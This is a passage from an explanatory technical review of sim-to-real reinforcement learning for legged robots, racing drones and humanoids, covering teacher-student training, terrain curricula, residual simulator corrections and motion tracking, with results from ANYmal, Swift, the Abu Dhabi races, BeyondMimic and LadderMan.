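In the first stage, reinforcement learning trains a teacher that has privileged information. Besides the robot's own measurements, the teacher receives the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the slope under the foot, the contact forces, the friction and any outside push on the body. One part of its network compresses the privileged information into a short list of numbers, and the rest uses this list and the robot's measurements to choose an action. This stage took about twelve hours.

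In the second stage, a student learns to imitate the teacher from the robot's own measurements over the past two seconds. Training minimises

$$L = \big(\bar a(o,x) - a(o,H)\big)^2 + \big(\bar l(o,x) - l(H)\big)^2$$

where $o$ is the current measurement, $x$ the privileged information and $H$ the recent history. The first term compares the teacher's action $\bar a$ with the student's action $a$. The second compares the teacher's compressed description of the ground, $\bar l$, with the student's estimate of it, $l$. The student controls the simulated robot throughout this stage, while the teacher's network computes the right action for each situation that arises. The student therefore also practises recovering from its own mistakes. After about four more hours the teacher is no longer needed, and the student runs on the real robot.

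OpenAI gave privileged information to the critic that judged its policy's actions. For ANYmal, a teacher policy receives this information, and the student policy has a correct action to copy at every time step instead of learning from an occasional reward.

The history matters because it contains information about the ground. If a foot stops earlier than expected, it has probably hit something. When one of ANYmal's front feet caught on a 16.8 cm step, the policy lifted it to 22.5 cm on the next swing, compared with 12.9 cm on flat ground. Nobody had programmed this reflex. The policy's output still depended strongly on the leg measurements from the collision more than a second later. Policies with a shorter memory failed more often at steps, especially with the hind legs.

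### Ground that gets harder with practice

Lee and colleagues adjusted the terrain to the robot's skill during training, because a robot learns little from terrain that is too hard or too easy for it. They described each type of terrain by a few parameters, such as the height and width of stairs, and scored each setting by the share of time in which the robot moved faster than 0.2 m/s in the commanded direction. They aimed to train on settings that scored between 0.5 and 0.9.

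If the robot scores 0.97 on 5 cm stairs, 0.70 on 12 cm stairs and 0.20 on 20 cm stairs, the algorithm favours the 12 cm stairs. It keeps ten settings for each terrain type, copies those that most often fall in the target range, drops the others, and shifts the copies at random to neighbouring values. As the policy improves, the 12 cm stairs become too easy and the algorithm moves to higher ones. It occasionally brings back an old setting so that the robot can still handle it. A teacher trained on a fixed, uniform mixture of terrains succeeded much less often in the same tests, because it fell early on many of the terrains during training and learned little from those trials.

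### Mud, snow and a competition underground

Although the simulated ground was always rigid, the real robot walked through mud, snow, running water and thick vegetation. With the new policy, it averaged 0.45 m/s on moss and 0.34 m/s in mud, compared with 0.20 m/s on both for the earlier controller. It also walked at 0.25 m/s in dense vegetation, where the earlier controller failed.

To find out how the student policy could cope with materials that its simulator lacked, Lee and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the privileged information from the policy's internal values. In vegetation, the reconstruction showed a force pushing against the direction of travel. When the team attached a 10 kg load, which training had never included, it showed a downward force. The simulator had applied such forces as random pushes during training, and the responses the policy learned were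 apparently good enough for both vegetation and the load.

ANYmal faced a stricter test in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency in which robots explore underground sites. The rules forbade operators from physically helping their robots. Two ANYmals completed four 60-minute missions without the walking policy failing, and one of them descended a staircase sloping at about 45 degrees.

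The policy had obvious limits. The robot only trotted, and it moved cautiously because it had to feel its way. Lee and colleagues also note that it would walk off a cliff if commanded to.

### When the terrain map is wrong

Sight would help the robot avoid cliffs and move faster, but sensors are often wrong outdoors. A shiny floor can look like a trench to a depth camera, and snow may not register at all. Tall grass looks solid, and an overhead branch can appear as a wall on the robot's map. When the feet slip, the robot's estimate of its position is also wrong, so it puts new measurements in the wrong place on the map.

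Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, kept the teacher and student but gave both of them ground heights around each foot. The teacher received exact heights. The student received heights with three levels of error. Most often, 60% of the time, they were about as accurate as a working map. In 30% of cases whole areas were too high or too low, as in deep snow, and in 10% the heights were almost useless. The student's network contains a gate that controls how much of this information gets through:

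$$b = g(b') + \alpha \odot l^{e}$$

Here $b'$ is a provisional estimate of the robot's surroundings, computed from its own measurements, the map and its memory. The small network $g$ processes this estimate, and $l^{e}$ is the information from the map. Each number in $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies one item of map information ($\odot$ denotes this item-by-item multiplication). A value near 0 blocks the item and a value near 1 lets it through. Because $\alpha$ is computed from $b'$, the gate can close when the map disagrees with what the legs have encountered.

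The student learns to match the actions of a teacher that has accurate information about the ground. Relying on a false map makes the match worse, so training adjusts the gate to let map information through when it helps. This doesn't require anyone to label the map as good or bad.

The researchers tested this with misleading obstacles. A foam block looked solid to the sensors, so the robot stepped onto it and sank. The policy's estimate of the ground height, which another network could read out, dropped within moments and stayed low after the foot had left the foam. The robot also walked into a block of clear acrylic as if the floor were flat, and the estimate rose. When its sensors were covered, the robot bumped into the first stair but then climbed the rest.

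In simulated comparisons, removing the gate made the biggest difference when the map was accurate. With a very poor map, policies with and without the gate performed similarly. The gate seems mainly to let the policy make full use of an accurate map, while the network's memory and the deliberately bad maps in training account for much of the policy's robustness.

With sight, the new policy walked at 1.2 m/s on flat ground, twice as fast as the blind one. It reliably climbed steps up to 30.5 cm high, whereas the blind policy began to struggle at 20 cm. The team also took ANYmal on a 2.2 km hiking loop on the Etzel, a Swiss mountain, with 120 metres of ascent, wet rock and tree roots. The robot reached the top in 31 minutes, compared with an estimate of 35 on the official sign, and finished the loop in 78 minutes, compared with 76 in a hiking planner. It never fell, though people stopped it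 to reattach a shoe and change batteries. The same policy controlled four ANYmals for more than 1,700 metres in the final of the underground competition, which their team won, again without a fall.

The team first built the simulated stairs from a grid of heights, which cannot represent a vertical face. The policy learned to exploit the slightly sloping edges and then did badly on real stairs, so the researchers rebuilt the simulated stairs from boxes. Narrow cliffs remained a danger because the robot cannot see what lies beyond the edge, and the policy acts as if the ground continues.

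### Thousands of robots on one chip

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) reports that the policy that hiked the Etzel took 120 hours to train. Rudin's team used a single graphics processor to train a policy with a terrain map in under 20 minutes and one for flat ground in under four.

They did this by simulating 4,096 robots at once in Isaac Gym, the predecessor of Isaac Lab. In each round, every robot takes 24 steps, about half a second of walking, and the algorithm then updates the policy from all the results:

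$$4{,}096 \text{ robots} \times 24 \text{ steps} = 98{,}304 \text{ samples}$$

After 1,500 rounds, the robots have together walked for about 34 simulated days. Adding more robots does not always help, because if the number of samples stays fixed, each robot takes fewer steps per round. With too few steps, the algorithm can no longer connect actions with their consequences, and performance drops sharply.

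With so many robots, the terrain curriculum can also be simpler. Rudin and colleagues laid out the terrain as one large field of tiles, arranged in levels like a computer game. Each stair step is 5 cm high at the lowest level and 20 cm at the highest. A robot that walks off its tile moves up a level, and one that covers less than half the commanded distance moves down. Robots that complete the top level restart at a random one.

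The fast policy could climb stairs on the real ANYmal, but errors in the terrain map made it less reliable than in simulation, and the team limited it to 0.6 m/s. Its training had no student stage to prepare it for bad maps. The 20 minutes of training therefore did not achieve the same thing as the 120 hours, and Rudin and colleagues say they were not aiming for the most robust policy. Fast training lets engineers change a reward or a terrain and see the result within the hour.

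### Estimating hidden physics while walking

*RMA* (short for "rapid motor adaptation"), by Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) at UC Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, used the idea of a privileged teacher differently. They used the A1, a cheaper 12 kg robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. They first trained a walking policy with access to hidden physical quantities: the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the local ground height. An encoder compressed these 17 numbers, $e$, into eight, $z = \mu(e)$, which the policy took as input.

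On a real robot nobody knows $e$. The researchers therefore trained an adaptation module, $\phi$, to estimate $z$ from the last half-second of joint measurements and commands, by minimising

$$\lVert \phi(\text{recent history}) - \mu(e) \rVert^2$$

The same command moves a leg differently under a heavy load or on a slippery floor, and the module bases its estimate on these differences. It updates the estimate ten times a second, while the walking policy runs a hundred times a second. Lee and colleagues' student learns to produce the teacher's actions, whereas rapid motor adaptation keeps the original walking policy and changes only where its eight numbers come from.

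In simulated tests with changing conditions, the success rates were:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| True hidden physics supplied | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation alone | 62.4% |
| Estimating the 17 physical values themselves | 56.5% |

Estimating the physical values did worst of these four because different causes can have the same effect. For example, a heavy load and weak motors may both make the body sag. The policy has to produce the right response, which is easier to infer than the exact cause.

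On the real A1, the method carried loads of up to 12 kg, the robot's own weight, with a high success rate. It crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. When the feet began to slip, two of the eight estimated numbers shifted. Outdoors, it succeeded in every trial on sand and mud, but in only 70% of trials going down steps on a trail. Most indoor tests had just five trials per method, so small differences between methods in those tests are weak evidence.

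Kumar and colleagues used no learned motor model and did not adjust the simulator to match their robot. Evidently, not every quadruped needs the motor network that was indispensable for ANYmal, with its springs.

### What a walking reward contains

All these policies depend on hand-written rewards. Rudin and colleagues' reward has nine terms. The simulator multiplies each term by its weight and adds up the results at every step. Each weight also includes the length of the time step, which is omitted here.

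| Term | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Match the commanded speed | $\varphi(v^{*}_{xy} - v_{xy})$ | 1 |
| Match the commanded turning rate | $\varphi(\omega^{*}_{z} - \omega_{z})$ | 0.5 |
| Don't bounce | $-v_z^2$ | 4 |
| Don't roll or pitch | $-\lVert\omega_{xy}\rVert^2$ | 0.05 |
| Move joints gently | $-\lVert\ddot q\rVert^2 - \lVert\dot q\rVert^2$ | 0.001 |
| Use little torque | $-\lVert\tau\rVert^2$ | 0.00002 |
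| Don't change commands abruptly | $-\lVert\dot q^{*}\rVert^2$ | 0.25 |
| Avoid collisions | $-n_{\text{collisions}}$ | 0.001 |
| Take long steps | $\sum_{\text{feet}} (t_{\text{air}} - 0.5)$ | 2 |

An asterisk marks a commanded value. The symbols $v$ and $\omega$ are the body's velocity and rate of rotation, $q$ is the joint angles, $\tau$ is the torques, and $t_{\text{air}}$ is the number of seconds a foot spends in the air. The function $\varphi(x) = e^{-\lVert x\rVert^2/0.25}$ equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. If the command is 1 m/s, $\varphi$ is 0.85 for a robot moving at 0.8 m/s, 0.37 for one moving at 0.5 m/s, and 0.02 for one standing still.

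The torque penalty can be large despite its tiny weight, because it sums the squares of the motor torques. When twelve motors each produce 20 newton-metres, the penalty is about 0.10. At 40 newton-metres it is 0.38, a large part of the reward the robot can get for matching the commanded speed. The term for long steps is included mostly because it makes the gait look better. When Rudin and colleagues trained Cassie, a two-legged robot, in simulation, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot.

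The penalties save energy and protect the hardware, but they also help a policy transfer by discouraging the movements that the simulator models least accurately. Abrupt commands bring out fast vibrations and delays, which simulators reproduce poorly. Hwangbo and colleagues say that their motor network, whose inputs are 0.01 seconds apart, may miss effects faster than about 100 cycles per second, and that a penalty on sudden changes in torque partly makes up for this. High torque is also risky because simulators often leave out voltage sag. Penalties on slipping and hard footfalls discourage gaits that depend on the exact details of contact.

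The evidence for this comes mostly from engineering experience. Kumar and colleagues penalized their robot for mechanical work and sudden changes in ground force, and found that it could walk on a real wooden floor even with the adaptation module switched off. But they had also trained it on uneven ground, so the penalties cannot fully explain this result.

Penalties can also backfire. If they are strong from the start, the policy learns to stand still, because moving brings more penalty than reward. Hwangbo and colleagues started them at 30% of full strength and raised them gradually, so that the robot first learned to move and then refined its movement. They also limited the penalty for speed errors. Without a limit, a policy early in training would build up so much penalty by continuing that the best strategy would be to fall over and end the trial.

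### Work in 2026

*Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) continues the work on terrain that adapts to the learner. *SOMA* (2026), which cites Rudin and colleagues' work on parallel training, goes beyond walking by using a quadruped to manipulate stacks of objects.

*Enhancing Sim2Real Transfer for Torque-Controlled Robots through Real2Sim Dynamics Estimation* (Bargellini, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) applies the same combination of measurement, randomisation and penalties to a seven-jointed robot arm, trained to reach targets by commanding torques directly. The researchers recorded the real arm's movements and used an evolutionary algorithm to find the friction and inertia values that best reproduced them. During training they varied the friction by only 10% and the inertia by 5%, since wider ranges made learning unstable and narrower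 ones made the policy less adaptable. Their reward penalised acceleration about three times as heavily at the start of a movement, and twice as heavily at the target, as it did halfway through. On the real arm, the policy brought the hand close to its targets and held it there.

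## The racing drone Swift

In June 2022 an autonomous drone called Swift raced three champion human pilots and won 15 of 25 races. A team from the University of Zurich and Intel had trained Swift's policy in simulation, then used about 50 seconds of real flight to correct the simulator's remaining errors. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift as the first autonomous mobile robot, to the team's knowledge, to reach world-champion level in a real-world sport.

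In drone racing, pilots steer small four-propeller drones through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show video from the drone's camera. The contest took place in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. A professional pilot designed the 75-metre track, which had seven square gates. The first drone to complete three laps won. The hardest part of the track was the split S, a half-loop down through one gate and back through another. The human pilots had a week to practise. Their drones had the same shape, motors and weight as Swift, with ballast in place of Swift's computer and extra camera.

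### What the policy receives and controls

Swift carried all its sensors and computers. One system estimated the drone's movement by tracking visible features from image to image and combining this with accelerometer and gyroscope readings. The estimate drifted, especially when fast flight blurred the images, so a neural network also detected the corners of the gates. The team had given Swift a map of the track, so it could calculate its position from where the corners appeared in the image. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, used these positions to correct the drift.

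The policy's input is 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's estimated position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the positions of the next gate's four corners, and four for the policy's own previous command. It receives no images. It outputs the total thrust and the rate of rotation about each of three axes, the same commands that human pilots give, and a conventional flight controller turns these into motor commands. The network has about 21,000 parameters, compared with 14 million for OpenAI's cube policy.

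The reward at each step is

$$r_t = \lambda_1\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + \lambda_2\, e^{\lambda_3 \delta^4} + r_t^{\text{cmd}} - r_t^{\text{crash}}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the centre of the next gate, $\delta$ is the angle between the camera's line of sight and that centre, and the $\lambda$s are fixed weights. The first term rewards progress. The second is largest when the camera points straight at the gate, which helps the drone estimate its position. The command term encourages smooth control, and a crash costs 5 and ends the trial.

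No term in the reward measures time. A drone that gets ten metres closer to a gate earns the same total from the first term at any speed. Speed is still rewarded because a faster drone passes more gates in a trial, which lasts at most 1,500 steps, and because later rewards count for less. Training on 100 simulated drones at once took 100 million steps, or 50 minutes on a workstation.

### Correcting the simulator

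The simulator was already detailed. It modelled the sagging battery voltage, predicted the flight controller's motor commands to within 1%, and calculated aerodynamic forces with formulas fitted to real flights. The team did not randomise the drone's physics. Instead, they measured what the simulator still got wrong:

1. They trained a first policy in simulation.
2. They flew it on the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total. External motion-capture cameras gave the policy the drone's exact position, while the onboard system recorded its own estimates.
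3. They compared the onboard estimates with the exact positions, and the real accelerations with the simulated ones.
4. They fitted a model to each kind of error and added both models to the simulator.
5. They trained the policy for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. It could then race using only the onboard sensors.

Engineers call such a correction a residual model, because it learns only what remains after the physics engine has made its prediction:

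$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t) + \Delta(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ the action, $f_{\text{sim}}$ the simulator's prediction and $\Delta$ the learned correction. Swift's dynamics correction is an extra acceleration, which the simulator includes when it computes the next state. To find it, the program looks up the five recorded moments most similar to the current one and averages the simulator's errors at those moments. If the real drone accelerated by 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.8 m/s² less than the simulator predicted, the program subtracts 1.5 m/s² from the predicted acceleration. Without this correction, the simulated drone would be 75 cm ahead of the real one after a second of such flight.

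The lookup always returns the same output for the same situation, which suits the dynamics errors because they were largely repeatable. The perception errors were more random, so the team modelled them with Gaussian processes, which fit a range of plausible smooth curves to the data. During training, the simulator drew different curves from this range, which exposed the policy to many variations of the drift seen in real flights. This resembles domain randomisation, except that the amount of variation comes from measurements.

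A residual model can need little data because the physics engine already predicts most of the motion. Swift's dynamics correction used 800 to 1,000 samples, compared with over a million for ANYmal's motor network. But Swift needed more real data than the 50 seconds, since its aerodynamic formulas also came from motion-captured flights on the race track. The corrections are specific to the track, the drone and its sensors. A second round of measurement and training changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds, so one round was enough here.

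Researchers have since applied learned corrections to other parts of a simulator, and to the actions of humanoid robots. To correct simulated collisions, He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, trained a network to imitate 100,000 of them, then used as few as ten real collisions to estimate friction and damping and adjust the network slightly. A robot arm trained with the corrected simulator succeeded twice as often at a task that required repeatedly pushing a block.

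### The races against three champions

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins | Swift's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, twice winner of the MultiGP World Cup | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 10 |

The win count alone is weak evidence that Swift was the better racer. If Swift and its opponents were equally good, Swift would still win at least 15 of 25 races about 21% of the time. The lap times are stronger evidence. Over hundreds of laps, Swift was faster on average and more consistent than each human pilot, although the pilots did not always fly as fast as they could. Gizmodo reports Swift's best lap time as 17.47 seconds, but that must be the time for a three-lap race. Vanover, the fastest human, was half a second slower.

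Swift lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate and only two by being slower. It had no information about its opponent's position and flew just as fast when it was ahead as when it was behind, while a human pilot with a clear lead could slow down to avoid a crash.

Swift gained most of its advantage at the start, where it took off 120 milliseconds earlier on average than the human pilots, and in tight turns. In the split S, the human pilots were faster at the beginning and end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the critic's estimates of future reward let the policy optimise over a longer stretch of track, whereas human pilots plan about one gate ahead. Swift also turned to face the next gate later than the human pilots, even though it was rewarded for keeping the gate in view. It had apparently learned to fly some manoeuvres using other position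 cues.

The drone had some advantages unrelated to skill. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and could measure accelerations that a pilot on the ground cannot feel. But its camera took 30 images a second, while the pilots' cameras took 120.

### Comparison with other controllers

In simulation, the team compared Swift with a policy trained only in an idealised simulator, one trained with domain randomisation, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path, using a model of the drone to keep recalculating the best commands. With simple physics and exact positions, all four completed the track, and the conventional controller was the fastest. With more realistic aerodynamics or perception errors, none of the three alternatives completed a lap, while Swift slowed only slightly.

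This test favoured Swift because Swift had trained on the test's model of perception errors. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, and repeated part of it after giving the alternatives the same error model. The alternatives then completed more of the track, but only Swift completed it reliably. The researchers also report that no conventional method has matched Swift's lap times, even with exact positions from motion capture.

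### What the result depended on

Swift had a map of the track it raced on, and the data used to correct its simulator had been collected on that same track. Its gate detector relied on the surroundings looking as they had in training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. Human pilots could hit a gate at full speed and continue if the drone still worked, but Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash. Swift did not need motion capture to race, but the team had needed motion capture to measure the simulator's errors.

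### Abu Dhabi in 2025 and 2026

A competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 removed some of these conditions. The organisers supplied the drones, each with a single forward-facing camera, and banned motion capture even for preparation. Teams had a map of the gates but could not measure the track precisely. A drone from Delft University of Technology won both the time trial and a knockout tournament against human pilots, beating three world champions in a row. The European Space Agency, whose laboratory helped develop the technology, calls this the first such victory in an international competition (ESA, 2025). DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, contrasts the Delft victory with Swift's win in a controlled setting.

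The official results make the head-to-head victory look less decisive. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Delft drone finished its first two knockout races in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, but neither opponent has a recorded time, and neither drone has one for the final. The difference in speed is clearer from the last two opponents' best times in their other races, which were 19.71 and 20.74 seconds. The Delft drone reached about 100 km/h.

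The Delft drone's policy was also trained in simulation, but without residual models, because the ban on motion capture ruled out Swift's way of measuring errors. The Delft team fitted a fairly simple simulator to flight data and then varied its physical parameters, mostly by 40 to 50%. This method, called domain randomisation, worked well, although it had failed in the Swift team's comparison. The two results are hard to compare directly because the simulators, the randomisation and the position-estimation systems all differed.

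The policy controlled the motors directly, 500 times a second. An early version kept switching them between minimum and maximum power, which overheated the real motors. The simulator did not model motor temperature, so the switching did not lower the policy's reward in training. A penalty on large changes in the motor commands fixed the problem.

The simulator predicted the real finishing times well, but not how often the drone would crash, because it did not reproduce the errors of the vision system. Hard turns also pushed the accelerometer beyond its 16 g limit, and the false readings caused several crashes. The team solved the accelerometer problem by running the simulator's equations of motion on the drone. When a reading differed too much from the calculated acceleration, the drone used the calculated value instead.

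Another team at the same event built its system around planned paths and reached a top speed of 43.2 km/h in the time trial, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025). The teams also used different vision systems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

In January 2026 a human pilot, MinChan Kim of South Korea, beat the drone of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five races to four. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that Kim often let the drone lead early and flew cleanly while waiting for it to make a mistake. In the deciding race, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said this inability to recover was the main difference between the drone and Kim, and that unfamiliar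 lighting and air disturbed by other drones could also cause trouble. Swift had much the same weaknesses in 2022.

The institute's drone had also flown the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds, according to Bernama. The head of the organising company told DroneLife (2026) that software accounted for almost all of the year's improvement in speed and stability. Races between several autonomous drones were still chaotic. In one four-drone race, two drones clipped gates almost immediately, a third spun off course and only one finished.

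The Delft group then trained a single policy, again in simulation, to turn camera images into motor commands. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) trained it with a world model, a network that learns to predict how the drone and its surroundings will change. During training, the world model also learned to reconstruct privileged information from the simulator. On the real drone, it can therefore estimate the drone's state and physical properties itself, and the policy can fly a different drone without retraining.

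## Humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, humanoid robots trained in simulation turned cartwheels, climbed ladders and played football, but they were less reliable at fetching an object from a table. Their training builds on the methods used for ANYmal, especially parallel simulation and randomised physics. But a humanoid is harder to balance because it stands on two feet and has more joints. The Unitree G1, a 1.3-metre robot that most of the projects below used, has 29 motorised joints, while ANYmal has twelve.

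The reward is also harder to write. A formula that rewards speed and penalizes energy use may produce a gait that works but looks nothing like a person's, and it is hard to think of any formula that would produce a cartwheel. Most teams therefore record a person's movements and reward the policy for copying them, which roboticists call motion tracking.

### From a person's movements to a robot's

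A robot cannot copy a recording directly, because its limbs have different proportions from a person's. Converting the movement to the robot's body is called retargeting. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, retargeted movements from videos of people:

1. Software estimated the person's movement in three dimensions and expressed it as poses of a standard digital human body.
2. A simulated character tried to perform each movement. The team discarded those it could not copy, since errors in the estimate can make a movement physically impossible.
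3. The team changed the proportions of the digital body to resemble the robot's, matching 12 body parts.
4. They calculated the robot poses that kept these parts as close as possible to those of the digital body.

Shi's *From Sim2Real 1.0 to 4.0 for Humanoid Whole Body Control* describes an earlier project that applied a similar filter to more than 10,000 recorded human movements. In that project, the simulated robot itself attempted the movements, controlled by a policy with complete information about its state, and the researchers removed the ones it could not perform.

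### Copying recordings several minutes long

Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, trained policies for the G1 to follow recordings of about three minutes, each containing many different movements. The main part of the reward compares the robot's body parts with the recording at every step:

$$r_{\text{track}} = \sum_{\chi} e^{-\bar e_\chi/\sigma_\chi^2}$$

The sum has four terms, for position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. In each term, $\bar e_\chi$ is the squared error averaged over selected body parts, and $\sigma_\chi$ sets how much error is tolerable. If $\sigma$ for position were 30 cm (an invented value), the term would be 0.89 with every body part 10 cm out of place, 0.37 at 30 cm and 0.02 at 60 cm. Three penalties discourage the policy from pushing joints to their limits, changing commands abruptly and letting the robot's limbs collide with each other.

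A robot that is pushed or slips drifts off the recorded path. If the reward compared absolute positions, a robot half a metre off course would lose reward for every limb, however well it was dancing. The team therefore shifted and turned the recording to follow the robot's torso, but left the recorded height unchanged.

Long recordings also contain a few very hard moments. Liao and colleagues divided each recording into one-second pieces and started more training trials in the pieces where the robot tended to fail. They also started more trials in the seconds leading up to a failure, because the mistake that causes a fall usually comes shortly before it. Policies trained this way completed three long recordings within 10,000 rounds, whereas training without this method was still failing after 30,000 rounds, at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balancing pose.

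The team randomised only three physical properties: the floor's friction, the calibration of the joints and the torso's centre of mass. They also disturbed the simulated robot during training. They put more effort into the joints, which they made fairly soft. Animators often make joints stiff so that a character follows a recording precisely, but on a real robot stiff joints amplify sensor noise and absorb impacts badly.

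The researchers first tested the policies in a second simulator. They picked 25 of the 40 recordings in a public collection, largely at random, and the policies completed all 25. For the real robot, they chose 29 difficult clips that fitted their limited test space. The G1 performed two cartwheels in a row, jumps with a full turn, sprints and a Charleston. It also repeated the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo's goal celebration, a jump with a half-turn, five times in a row. Liao and colleagues give no success rate for motion tracking on the real robot, but they mention occasional failures when the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, particularly while getting up from the ground.

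They then trained a single network on walking data produced by such policies. An operator can steer this network towards a new goal, without retraining it, by supplying a formula that scores possible movements. In 50 simulated runs per task, the robot stayed upright under repeated pushes every time and followed joystick commands 80% of the time. The network also worked on the real robot, with help from a motion-capture system.

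### Learning corrections from real runs

Gao and colleagues used real data to correct the simulator, as Swift's designers had done for their drone. Swift's correction changed the simulated drone's acceleration. Gao's team instead corrected the commands:

$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\ a_t + \pi^{\Delta}(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the policy's command in state $s_t$, and $\pi^{\Delta}$ is a second network that changes the command before the simulator applies it. The method has four steps:

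1. Train a tracking policy in the ordinary simulator.
2. Run it on the real robot, recording its commands and movements with motion capture.
3. Place the simulated robot in each recorded state, apply the recorded command plus a correction, and reward the second network when the simulated robot ends up where the real one did. A penalty keeps the corrections small.
4. Freeze the second network and continue training the tracking policy in the corrected simulator. Then run that policy on the robot without the second network.

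Suppose the simulator overestimates the strength of the leg motors, so a command that makes the simulated robot jump doesn't lift the real one off the ground. The second network learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated robot also fails to jump. With further training, the tracking policy can then find a movement that works with weaker legs.

Gao and colleagues first tested the method by using another simulator, Genesis, in place of the real world. On the hardest movements, they measured how far body parts were from their recorded positions:

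| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| No correction | 175 mm |
| Adjusting masses and motor settings to fit the data | 186 mm |
| Learned correction to the next state | 190 mm |
| Learned correction to the command | 129 mm |

Two of the three ways of using the data made tracking slightly worse than no correction. One of them, correcting the next state, let small errors grow as the simulation ran, which the researchers blame on overfitting. They also tried random changes to the commands, which can make a policy more robust. These helped, but the error was still at least 150 mm, compared with 126 mm for the learned correction in the same test.

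The real experiments were much harder to run. Correcting 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips, but fast movements overheated the motors, and two G1 robots broke during data collection. The team therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, whose mechanical linkage is hard to model, and used 100 clips. The average error for a kick fell 18%, from 61.2 to 50.2 mm. For a celebration by the basketball player LeBron James, which was not in the data, it fell 30%, from 159 to 112 mm. Both reductions are well below the "up to 52.7%" in the paper's conclusion.

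Gao's team had shown Ronaldo's celebration among other movements, and Liao and colleagues later reproduced it without learned corrections, so careful modelling can evidently be enough for such a movement. Liao's team did not publish tracking errors for the real robot, so it is unclear which method copies a movement more accurately.

### Company demonstrations and measured trials

Companies have shown impressive humanoids but published few measurements. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a walking policy that the company trained on thousands of simulated copies of its Figure 02 robot, each with different physical properties. Figure rewarded the policy for copying human walking, following speed commands, saving energy and withstanding pushes. On the real robot, a control loop measures and corrects the torque at the joints thousands of times a second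 to compensate for errors in the simulated motors. A video shows ten robots walking with the same policy, without individual adjustment. This is good evidence that the policy tolerates small differences between robots, but Figure does not say how far the robots walked or how often they fell.

In September 2026 the company Skild AI presented a G1 that plays football against people and other robots. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the robot's policy trained for more than 140 simulated years in self-play, against copies or earlier versions of itself. Before self-play, the policy practised dribbling and kicking, with a separate reward and a human example for each drill. The drills matter because a robot that can barely kick almost never scores, so the algorithm would learn little from a reward for goals alone.

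In the self-play stage, Skild trained the policy to score goals against recent versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did. Skild says that the robots learned to shield the ball, tackle and get up after falling without separate rewards for these skills, and that some passing appeared in games with four players. The company has not yet explained how it transferred the policy to real robots, and the announcement includes no match results.

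An earlier paper, *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published by Google DeepMind in 2024, describes a miniature humanoid that learned to play one-against-one football, including how to anticipate the ball and block shots.

Georgia Tech's announcement *Researchers Create Faster, Cheaper Way to Teach a Humanoid Robot to Walk* describes a controller for varied terrain from a team led by doctoral student Feiyang Wu. It reports that training takes less computation than the leading methods and that the robot also handled surfaces it had not been trained on, but it gives no success rates.

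In *LadderMan*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to climb ladders from a single recording of a person climbing one ladder, and counted its successes and failures. Exact copying fails on other ladders because the rungs are in different places, so the team relaxed the reward for copying the upper body and added a reward for placing hands and feet correctly on the rungs. They trained a separate policy for each of many ladder shapes, then used these as teachers for one policy that uses a depth camera. They trained this final policy with imitation and reinforcement learning at the same time.

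Thin rungs are difficult for a depth camera. On the real robot, Zhao's team used a pretrained vision network to produce cleaner depth images. During training they also sometimes blanked out everything except the rungs, so that the policy would not depend on the shape of the rails. They then removed these measures one at a time and ran ten trials on each of three real ladders:

| Version | Ladder A | Ladder B | Ladder C |
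|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning in the final stage | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Without the pretrained vision network | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Without blanking out the surroundings | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

He and Xu call for this kind of comparison, and the differences are large enough to be convincing despite the small number of trials. Two of the three measures deal with vision, which suggests that seeing the ladder was at least as big an obstacle as the physics of climbing it.

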